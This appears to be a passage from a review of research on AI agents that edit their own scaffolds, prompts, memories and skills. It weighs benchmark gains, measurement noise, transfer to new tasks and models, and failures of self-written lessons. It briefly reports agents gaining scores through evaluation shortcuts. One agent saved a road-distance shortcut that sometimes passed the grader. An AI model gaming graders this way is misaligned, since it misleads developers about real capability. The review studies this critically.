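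In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, knowing that its removal would be a large improvement. PACE accepted only that removal. Greedy acceptance made about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE and greedy acceptance ended with the same accuracy. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, so the benefit came from requiring evidence before accepting an edit. The betting procedure mainly saved some evaluations.

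Hu and Tang found less benefit from strict rules. None of the rules in their main study beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, and on TREC, using an ordinary significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain. They used as few as 16 selection questions, and a good edit may not win on enough of them to pass. The rules therefore prevent pointless edits but can't identify good ones without enough data. Preventing pointless edits still has some value for safety, because it leaves fewer chances for drift.

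### Which gains are safe from this criticism?

Some researchers who build these systems score their results on held-out tasks, repeat the measurements and find effects larger than the noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* split a travel-planning benchmark into 48 development tasks and 72 held-out tasks before the experiment began. It averaged four runs for each measurement, treated differences below 0.035 as noise, and measured the scaffold again after every accepted edit. On the held-out tasks, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.32 to 0.44 for one with 9 billion. The smaller model's improvement was easy to detect because it affected so many tasks. That model had often got stuck in loops, and the share of tasks on which it delivered any plan rose from 55% to 90%.

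*Scale and Selection* (2026) reports a similar success with an agent that controls a simulated kitchen robot. When the search accepted every revision, the agent's score rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 38%. When each revision had to beat the current scaffold on the training cases, the largest search rejected 22 of 30 revisions, but the held-out success rate rose from 51% to 67%. Accepted scaffolds averaged 54.0% on held-out tasks and rejected ones 50.9%, so selection here was somewhat better than chance.

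Careful measurement doesn't always show a gain from scaffold search. In repeated searches by Chen and colleagues, Meta-Harness gained 6.7 points on the tasks it searched on but nothing on held-out office work. The *CoTrace* team tested one scaffold twice with the same model and solved 61 of 102 tasks the first time and 66 the second. The team doesn't call these tasks a test set because it had used them to choose between versions. Wang and colleagues report sixteen changes in score, and only five are larger than twice their standard error, judging by the spread between the eight passes they ran. All five are gains of 4.4 points or more from AHE or HyperAgents, and each comes from a single search.

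Such checks are still uncommon. Variance estimates were missing in Zeng and colleagues' survey. Hu and Tang also cite Arce's 2026 audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, which found that studies commonly omit controls needed for valid results. According to the audit's title, most of the papers fail "two or more evaluation traps".

The builders' reply rules out luck as a plausible explanation for the largest gains. Shah and Kathrotia's agent went from solving 2 of 40 held-out tasks to solving 16, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points, both more than selection noise could plausibly produce. Large gains can still come from evaluation shortcuts, though, and the shortcut gains in Zeng and colleagues' audit were among the largest of all. Held-out tasks don't expose these shortcuts if the same faulty grader scores them. SWE-bench is less vulnerable because its hidden tests run the agent's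 code, and *Harness-Delta Attribution* attributed only 5% of the average gain there to overfitting.

Gains of a few points from a single search may not survive repeated measurement. These include Meta-Harness's 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 and most of the small improvements on mature scaffolds. Some may be real, but finding out which would take many more runs. Real gains are even harder to identify when an agent edits itself at runtime, because it often gets only one attempt at each task and no hidden tests to check whether an edit helped.

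## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and new models?

A gain that survives repeated measurement can still disappear when the agent's work changes. An edited scaffold may not help with unseen tasks of the same kind, on other benchmarks, or with another model, and further rounds of editing may add to the gain or undo it. A developer who freezes a scaffold needs the gain to carry over to users' tasks, which are unseen and often of a different kind. If the gain doesn't carry over to other models, the developer has to repeat the search for a better scaffold whenever a new model comes out. Later rounds matter most for runtime editing, because its advantage over a frozen scaffold has to build up as the agent works.

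### Unseen tasks of the same kind

*Evo-Bench* reports some of the largest gains on unseen tasks. It compares nine models as scaffold editors. Each editor had up to 20 rounds to improve a scaffold for the same task model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 160 tasks from five benchmarks. The final test used 448 other tasks from those benchmarks. The last row of the table combines three hand-built scaffolds, one for each kind of work.

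| Who built the scaffold | Web search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest of the nine) | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| People | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain came from web search. The seed had only a shell and a tool for submitting answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for finding and reading web pages. In office work, where the seed wasn't missing such an obvious tool, no editor gained more than 3.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold beat the human-made one on general tasks, but by only two tasks out of 64, in a single run.

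The choice of tasks also favours large gains. The benchmark's makers tested 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and preferred tasks on which better scaffolds scored higher. The 12 scaffolds came from searches by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places, so the selection may have helped them.

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain on ordinary bug reports. Meta-Harness searched for a better scaffold on 110 Python tasks, and performance on 50 others determined which version was kept. The chosen scaffold raised the success rate on 108 newer tasks from 34.0% to 39.2%.

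### Other benchmarks

Google's *RRSI* tries to find edits that help beyond the benchmark used in the search. In round t of T, a candidate may combine at most

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

separate edits. If the two limits are 5 and 1 (invented figures), the editor can combine five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Early rounds can therefore try larger redesigns, and later rounds show more clearly which edit changed the score.

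A critic model rejects any candidate that contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark before it is scored. A candidate may score below the best so far, but by no more than the unedited scaffold's score varies by chance. It may use more tokens only if its gain is large enough to justify them. The search also tracks which parts of the scaffold have stopped producing gains and prompts the editor to consider deleting them.

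The RRSI team searched for better scaffolds on one benchmark in each of three fields, then tested what it found, unchanged, on other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 did the tasks except where the table names another model.

| Searched on | Gain there (points) | Tested on | Gain there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 |
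| EngDesign (engineering) | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng | 4.3 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 1.1 | JobBench | 4.7 |
| | | GDPval | 3.5 |
| | | APEX-Agents | 3.7 |

In programming, less than a third of the gain carried over. In office work, the gain was larger on the other benchmarks than on the legal tasks, where the seed already scored 89.4%, leaving little room to improve. The gain on the search tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on other tasks. A comparison with four rival methods confirms this. They include *HarnessX* (2026), which builds scaffolds from interchangeable parts, and TTHE, which was designed to edit a scaffold at test time. All five methods started from the same seed and had the same number of candidates.

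| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | Unseen legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The methods score within a point of each other on unseen legal tasks and differ by more only on the other benchmarks. Without its limits, RRSI's search gained 3.4 points on the legal search tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. Extra computation may explain part of RRSI's lead over the seed, since RRSI's scaffold used 55% more tokens per attempt and the seed was not given a matching budget. But the rival scaffolds used even more tokens and gained less.

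RRSI's advantage did not reappear when a competitor re-ran the method. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) ran the searches on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested the resulting scaffolds on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from other repositories. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the seed scaffold scored 73.2% on DeepSWE. RRSI and Self-Harness each improved on that by 0.3 points, while Meta-Harness fell 4.1 points below it, despite gaining 2.0 on the search tasks. The re-run used the RRSI candidate with the highest score on the search tasks, which may not be the one RRSI's own rules would have kept.

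TransHarness itself gained 3.2 points. Its edits pair advice with a trigger that controls when the agent sees it. For example, one edit prompts the agent to check whether its tests cover every requirement, but only after those tests have passed. When the agent received the same advice at the first opportunity, the score fell to 72.6%, slightly below the seed's.

Xia and colleagues repeated the search for three models, each in a simple scaffold and in its developer's own scaffold. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and test benchmark, by 3.5 points on average. The 95% intervals for their two best systems both include zero, so the consistency across combinations is better evidence than any single result. Gains from other searches have carried over less well. The sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* gained nothing on average on related benchmarks, and AHE's scaffold gained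 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Other models

A scaffold can stay in use after the model it was tuned for is replaced. Several teams have moved a finished scaffold to a different model without editing it further, and the table compares the gains, in points, on the original model and the new one.

| Study | Model used in the search | Gain | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) | A weaker Qwen model | 48.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.2 |
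| *RRSI* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.4 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 |
| *SEAGym* (2026) | A GLM model | 7.3 | GPT-5.4 | −3.6 |
| *SEAGym* | GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | A GLM model | −7.3 |

The gain was smaller with the new model every time, but that doesn't always mean the scaffold suited it badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro already solved 84.4% of the tasks in the old scaffold, so its 9.2-point gain was more than half of what was possible. SEAGym swapped AHE scaffolds between models, and its results are more worrying because each scaffold helped the model used in its search and hurt the other. Its four figures are all multiples of about 1.8 points, so each probably represents only a few tasks.

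The gain on a new model also depends on the search method. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.6 and then ran them with the weaker Haiku 4.5, which scored 30.0% in the default scaffold. GEPA's scaffolds raised that score by 1.4 points, Meta-Harness's by 0.2, and AutoSaddler's by 5.6.

There is less evidence about how an old scaffold works with a newer model from the same company, which a developer planning an upgrade needs to know. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in its search. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped the newer and stronger Opus 4.7 on unseen tasks, although they did not reliably help Sonnet 4.5. Neither result suggests that a scaffold tuned for one model holds back a newer model.

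*Evo-Bench* calls its scaffolds "highly transferable", but the experiment behind this claim repeated the search for each new task model. The experiment shows that the editors can improve scaffolds for several models, but not that a scaffold finished for one model works with another.

### Further rounds of editing

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether a second search builds on the first. The researchers work for RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL, one of the three methods they compared. Each method could use 200 attempts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new hard tasks and gave each method another 200 attempts to improve its agent on all 22. The table shows success rates in percent, with two attempts per task. The middle column is calculated from the other published scores.

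| Method | 12 original tasks, after first search | 10 new tasks, after first search | All 22, after first search | All 22, after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | 62.5 | 50 | 56.8 | |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 35 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6 | 70 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 65 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that fixes new tasks by breaking tasks the agent could already solve. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains accumulated only with this kind of protection, but the evidence is weak. Between the two searches, RELAI-VCL's agent gained two successes in 44 attempts, on tasks that the second search had used. On the ten new tasks, Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL, although they credit only RELAI-VCL with positive transfer to unseen tasks.

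GEPA's score may have dropped on the new tasks because it filled its prompt mostly with lessons about particular tasks, which are little use on new ones. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search and 195 in the second. However, the drop was only three attempts out of 20.

In longer searches, the scaffold often gets worse before the search ends. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, *HarnessX* reached 63.6% in its third round and fell to 50.9% by its fifth, though this was still about 5 points above its starting scaffold. The published gains are for the best round. In *VERSE*, the scaffold with the best validation score did at least as well on test tasks as the final one in 15 of 18 searches, and up to 6.8 points better. A developer can go back to the better version before freezing the scaffold. An agent that edits its own scaffold while in use would need a similar test to determine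 when to return to an earlier version.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also let the editor rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. At first it could not run a draft before submitting it, and none of its six rounds produced a scaffold that beat the seed in validation. When it could try drafts on a training task, it produced a scaffold that scored 41.1% on the test tasks. The scaffold from an editor that could try drafts but not rewrite itself scored 39.8%, and the one from ordinary Meta-Harness, whose editor could do neither, scored 39.2%. Each figure comes from a single search, so differences this small may be chance.

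### Do stronger models gain more?

If gains from editing grew with model strength, a freeze would give up larger gains with each new generation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by separating the ability to write useful edits from the ability to use them. They paired various editors and task models on a stream of tasks. The agent attempted each batch before the editor saw the results, so the edits could not contain answers to the tasks being scored.

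They measured the benefit to each task model by trying three editors and taking the largest gain. The table shows this gain in points, with the score before editing in brackets. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, and SkillsBench tests whether agents can follow written procedures.

| Task model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (3.6) | +1.0 (3.6) | +5.8 (0.0) |
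| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (20.7) | +4.3 (25.0) | +1.1 (4.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (26.2) | +7.0 (28.0) | +7.0 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (66.0) | +3.6 (42.4) | +15.1 (5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (73.2) | +3.2 (54.0) | +3.5 (24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (74.2) | +3.6 (61.0) | +5.8 (25.6) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of medium strength benefit most. The gains on SWE-bench fit this conclusion well, but on SkillsBench the strongest and weakest models gained the same. Taking the best of three editors also makes every gain look somewhat larger than it is.

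Their explanation for the weak models is convincing. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a written skill in 25% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in 96%. When Qwen3-32B did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. *Beyond the Model* (2026) similarly reports that very weak models may be unable to use a complex hand-built scaffold at all, although the advantage of hand-built scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent generally shrinks as models improve.

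Strong models have fewer failures left to fix and more successes to lose. Xia and colleagues express this as

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q,

where p is the success rate before editing, r the share of failures that the new scaffold fixes, and q the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose an edit fixes 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. An agent that starts at 40% gains 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 14 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 2.

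This effect depends on the difficulty of the tasks as much as on the model. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Fable 5 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They were 12.7 points apart on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Opus 4.8 solved only 21.1% of tasks and Fable 5 solved 33.8%. Scaffold edits could also have more effect on a benchmark with that much room for improvement. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, letting the agent edit its scaffold added 34 points for Opus 4.8 and 17 for the lower-scoring GPT-5.6 Terra. So the shrinking gains on older benchmarks are weak evidence that the performance lost to a freeze will shrink on harder tasks.

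Whether the choice of scaffold matters less as models grow also depends on how the difference is measured. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds around small models and found that the best one's lead narrowed as the models grew, because one rival improved faster with model size. The spread among all five did not shrink.

Stronger models are not always better editors, either. Lin and colleagues compared seven editors and found that the average gains from the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, the best editor was the small Qwen3.5-9B, ahead of Opus 4.6. But in *Evo-Bench*, the editors' gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points. The range may be wider there because the editors wrote whole programs, while Lin and colleagues' editors mostly wrote short procedures, which even a small model can do.

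*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks in improving AI, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on a working baseline, and 100 is the best result theoretically possible. No model averaged more than 6.2 on tasks about pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. The best model overall, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7, while GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, scored 24.9. These tasks go well beyond scaffolds, but this rapid progress suggests that results from today's scaffold-editing models may soon be out of date.

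### A scaffold search or the next model?

A developer who forbids an agent from editing its scaffold can still give it a newer model. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) shows how much a newer model helps, because it tested successive models in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Vals AI stopped adding models in October 2026.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Change from the model above (points) | Cost per task |
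|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5 | | $1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9 | +3.4 | $2.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | +12.7 | $0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6 | +3.0 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8 | +9.4 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3 | +1.5 | $1.34 |

These five upgrades added 6 points on average. RRSI also gained 6 points on this benchmark by editing the Terminus 2 scaffold with Opus 4.8, but it had searched for those edits on the same tasks. Opus 4.8 reached 80.2% in the edited scaffold, while Opus 5 reached 84.6% in plain Terminus 2. The later Claude models were also much cheaper per task, whereas edited scaffolds often cost more to run than the scaffolds they started from.

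For comparison, switching between hand-built scaffolds had mixed effects on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Moving Opus 4.7 from Terminus 2 to Claude Code added 3.6 points, less than the 8.5 points gained by replacing it with Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex added 5.2 points, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's own scaffold than in Terminus 2.

Scores from different testers are hard to combine. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% on the official leaderboard and 57.3% at Vals AI, a difference larger than the gain from any of these upgrades. Comparisons within one leaderboard are safer. On both leaderboards, a new model has sometimes added far more than the few points that scaffold searches usually add on unseen tasks.

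## What do agents gain from reflecting and writing their own instructions while they work?

A developer who freezes a scaffold can still switch to a newer model, but the agent learns nothing between model releases. An agent that writes down what it learns could keep improving in the meantime. Writing these notes is the simplest kind of runtime editing because it needs no new code. The agent writes text, and the scaffold adds it to later prompts.

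Suppose a web agent has to add up a shop's orders for March. The order list shows 20 rows per page, the agent adds up only the first page, and a checker rejects the total. The agent writes "I read only the first page" and tries again with all the pages. A freeze would allow this, as long as the scaffold discards that sentence when the task ends. With runtime editing, the scaffold could instead save the lesson "Order lists show 20 rows per page, so read every page before adding up." When a user asks a month later how many orders customers cancelled, the scaffold finds the lesson by its similarity to the request and adds it to the prompt, so the agent reads every page on the first attempt.

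### Reflection that ends with the task

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues published Reflexion, a system for having agents learn from their mistakes. After each failed attempt, the agent wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) points out that such methods build their text for single interactions, so the agent accumulates no long-term knowledge.

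Reflexion's agent received a signal when it failed. In the same year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, tested models that received no outside feedback. These models did not correct their own reasoning, and a plain vote among independent answers did better with the same number of model calls.

Current reasoning models check and revise their reasoning before they answer, but whether another round of reflection helps still seems to depend on outside feedback. In the five-attempt comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, revising earlier attempts did best when the agent could see test results, but added little when it could not. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. The agent solved 39.0% of the tasks without revising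 its work, and between 37.4% and 40.6% with up to five rounds of revision.

### Playbooks and memory banks

Larger gains come from systems that keep what they write. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE, had an agent maintain a "playbook" of short entries, such as strategies and common mistakes. (They are not the Zhang and Hu who built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) One model plays three roles:

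1. The generator attempts a task and marks the playbook entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. The curator turns the lessons into new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. The code also removes near-duplicates.

ACE adds entries one by one because a model that rewrites all its notes at once can destroy them. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system, rewrites its notes after every task. In one run on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks in several apps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

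Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of using ACE on AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. The agent either wrote its playbook on training tasks and left it fixed during the test, or added to the playbook after attempting each test task. The table shows success rates in percent. The average also includes a stricter score for groups of related tasks.

| Agent | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks | Average |
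|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 63.7 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, growing during the test | 65.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| ACE, fixed playbook | 76.2 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| ACE, growing from nothing | 67.9 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| ACE, growing from a playbook written in training | 69.6 | 66.0 | 59.5 |

ACE gained between 14 and 17 points. On average, a playbook that kept growing did no better than a fixed one. It did worse on normal tasks but better on challenge tasks, which probably had less in common with the training tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fixed playbook drew on correct answers to the training tasks. Without those answers, the fixed playbook averaged 57.2%.

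AppWorld gives an agent useful feedback even without correct answers, since faulty code produces an error message. In FiNER, where the model sorts items in financial reports into 139 types, nothing signals that an answer is wrong. A playbook that grew during this test raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the reflector saw the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback can fill a playbook with misleading entries. Access to correct answers mattered less on a second financial test, which involved calculations. The playbook raised accuracy there by 11 points without correct answers and 9 points with them.

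ReasoningBank stores separate lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. After every task, a model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It then extracts lessons, using one instruction for successes and another for failures. Before the next task, the scaffold retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Ouyang and colleagues report with and without this memory.

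| Model | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 → 48.8 | 34.2 → 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 → 53.9 | 54.0 → 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 → 46.3 | not reported |

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the WebArena gains. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 49.7% in one attempt with memory, but only 42.2% when it made five attempts without memory and submitted the best. Lessons from failures also contributed, since the model solved 46.5% when its memory was built only from successes.

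The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but its errors did little damage. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, success rates stayed about the same.

### A different task order turned the gain into a loss

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the WebArena test with the newer GPT-5 mini, running each setting three times. They also improved ReasoningBank's feedback by replacing the model's judgment of each task with the true result.

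Without any memory, the newer model solved 55.3% of the tasks in the original experiment, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with ReasoningBank. On the full set of 812 tasks, memory raised its success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory, an older system that saves step-by-step routines from successful attempts, lowered the success rate by 0.7 points.

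Both results depend on the order of the tasks. WebArena's numbering starts with easy ones. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. Earlier experiments followed this numbering, so the agents drew their first lessons from tasks they mostly solved. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways, ReasoningBank's success rate fell to 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory. In one of the shuffled orders, Agent Workflow Memory fell to 49.1%. Shuffling affected ReasoningBank much less on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, but memory had gained only 0.7 points there in the original order.

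Users don't sort their requests from easy to hard, so the shuffled result is the better guide to performance in deployment. Memory also made results vary more between runs. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons to find out what had gone wrong. Many recommended using a website's API, although the agent could only operate a browser. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, which was impossible in the test, so the agent could wait until time ran out. On map tasks, a slow page once led the agent to estimate a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface instead of the distance by road. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct. The agent saved the method as a lesson,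 and the earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the method later.

The lesson writer had received only a generic instruction, so Ye and colleagues gave it the grading criteria, error messages from the browser, and a list of actions the agent could not perform. The success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, but stayed below the rate without memory in both. Bad feedback and missing information therefore explain only part of the loss. The main experiments used one small model on web tasks. A stronger model might write better lessons, but it would also have fewer failures to learn from.

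### Do agents use the content of their lessons?

A memory can raise an agent's success rate even if the agent pays little attention to the content of the lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with the memories of four systems. Some memories contained full records of earlier attempts, and others contained condensed lessons. The researchers emptied the memories, scrambled them, or replaced them with unrelated material, and they replaced some lessons with meaningless characters.

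Tampering with full records usually lowered the success rate, but tampering with condensed lessons often made little difference. ReasoningBank is the clearest test because it stores only lessons. Removing its lessons from the prompt lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with unrelated or meaningless text had little effect. If the agent had ignored the replacement text, its success rate should have fallen as far as it did without lessons. So some of the benefit seems to come from having any block of text in that place. Run-to-run variation on WebArena could hide a real effect of a few points, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

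An agent can copy a past attempt closely without doing much better, so storing full records isn't necessarily the better choice. Ouyang and colleagues tested Synapse, which stores full records, and it gained only 0.9 to 1.6 points on WebArena, compared with 4.6 to 8.3 for ReasoningBank.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why lessons have so little influence. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models give more weight to the current task than to retrieved text, and on some tasks the model already knows enough. They also examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, a lesson drew the agent away from its goal in 45% of these failures. In another 32%, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the page, and in the rest it jumped to a conclusion.

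Vagueness is probably the most important of the three reasons, because specific lessons, such as E-Ledger's rules about hidden side effects, can matter a lot.

### Lessons from bad luck

A sound decision can fail by chance, and a lesson written afterwards may advise against repeating it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often this happens with 11 current models. In each of 256 invented scenarios, an agent could choose between two tools for a routine job. A log of at least 180 earlier runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. One more failure hardly changes such a record. For example, it lowers the success rate of a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs from 90.0% to 89.7%.

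A model used ReasoningBank's instruction to write a lesson about a run in which the better tool had failed. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The log and the failure were the same in both cases and the lesson contained no new evidence, so the difference came from how the model had explained the failure.

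The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log did not mention whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it stated that they were. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is somewhat reasonable, because the tool might still be broken. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed a clear effect, up to 35 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the three Claude 5.5 models, Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. Lucky successes by the worse tool had no comparable effect.

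Better instructions to the model that writes the lessons reduced the problem. Adding three sentences that told it to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time cut the share of wrong choices to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let the model write that nothing needed to change cut it to 3.1%. The scenarios are artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often real agents face such a choice. But agents that learn from single attempts will often encounter failures that were partly bad luck.

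### Skills and instruction files written in advance

Some agents write instructions before they start work instead of after a failure. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills written by people with skills that agents wrote for themselves. The people drew on their own expertise or public sources and could not include the solution to a particular task. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the human-written skills raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models need less help.

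For three of the combinations, the agent wrote skills for a task in one session without solving it, then attempted the task with those skills in a fresh session. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

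The self-written skills clearly didn't replace the human ones, but it is less clear that their content caused the losses of 8 to 12 points. Li and colleagues examined 12 selected Codex and Gemini runs and found that the agent never opened its skills in 10 of them. Unopened skills should not change the success rate. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, so writing the skills could use up effort that the task needed. However, some skills misled the agent. One contained the wrong assumption that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of about a thousand.

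The loss was much smaller on an earlier version of the benchmark, for which the survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average of 1.3 points across seven combinations. The two results are hard to compare because the benchmark's makers have since replaced some tasks and changed others, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes.

In both versions, the agents wrote their skills before trying the task, so they had no results to learn from. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the editors first saw the results of earlier tasks, and model-written skills raised scores on the same benchmark. This suggests that feedback matters more than who writes the skill.

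A growing collection of skills creates another problem because the agent has to pick the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even human-written skills helped much less on 84 SkillsBench tasks when the agent had to choose which to load, particularly when the options included irrelevant skills.

Instruction files for code repositories are far more common than skills tailored to a task. Coding agents load a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and many have a command that reads the code and writes one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents. Files written by the agent's own model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on 138 tasks from less popular repositories. Neither change was statistically significant, but the files raised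 the cost per task by 20% to 23%. Files written by the repositories' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which was also not significant, but they did significantly better than the model-written files.

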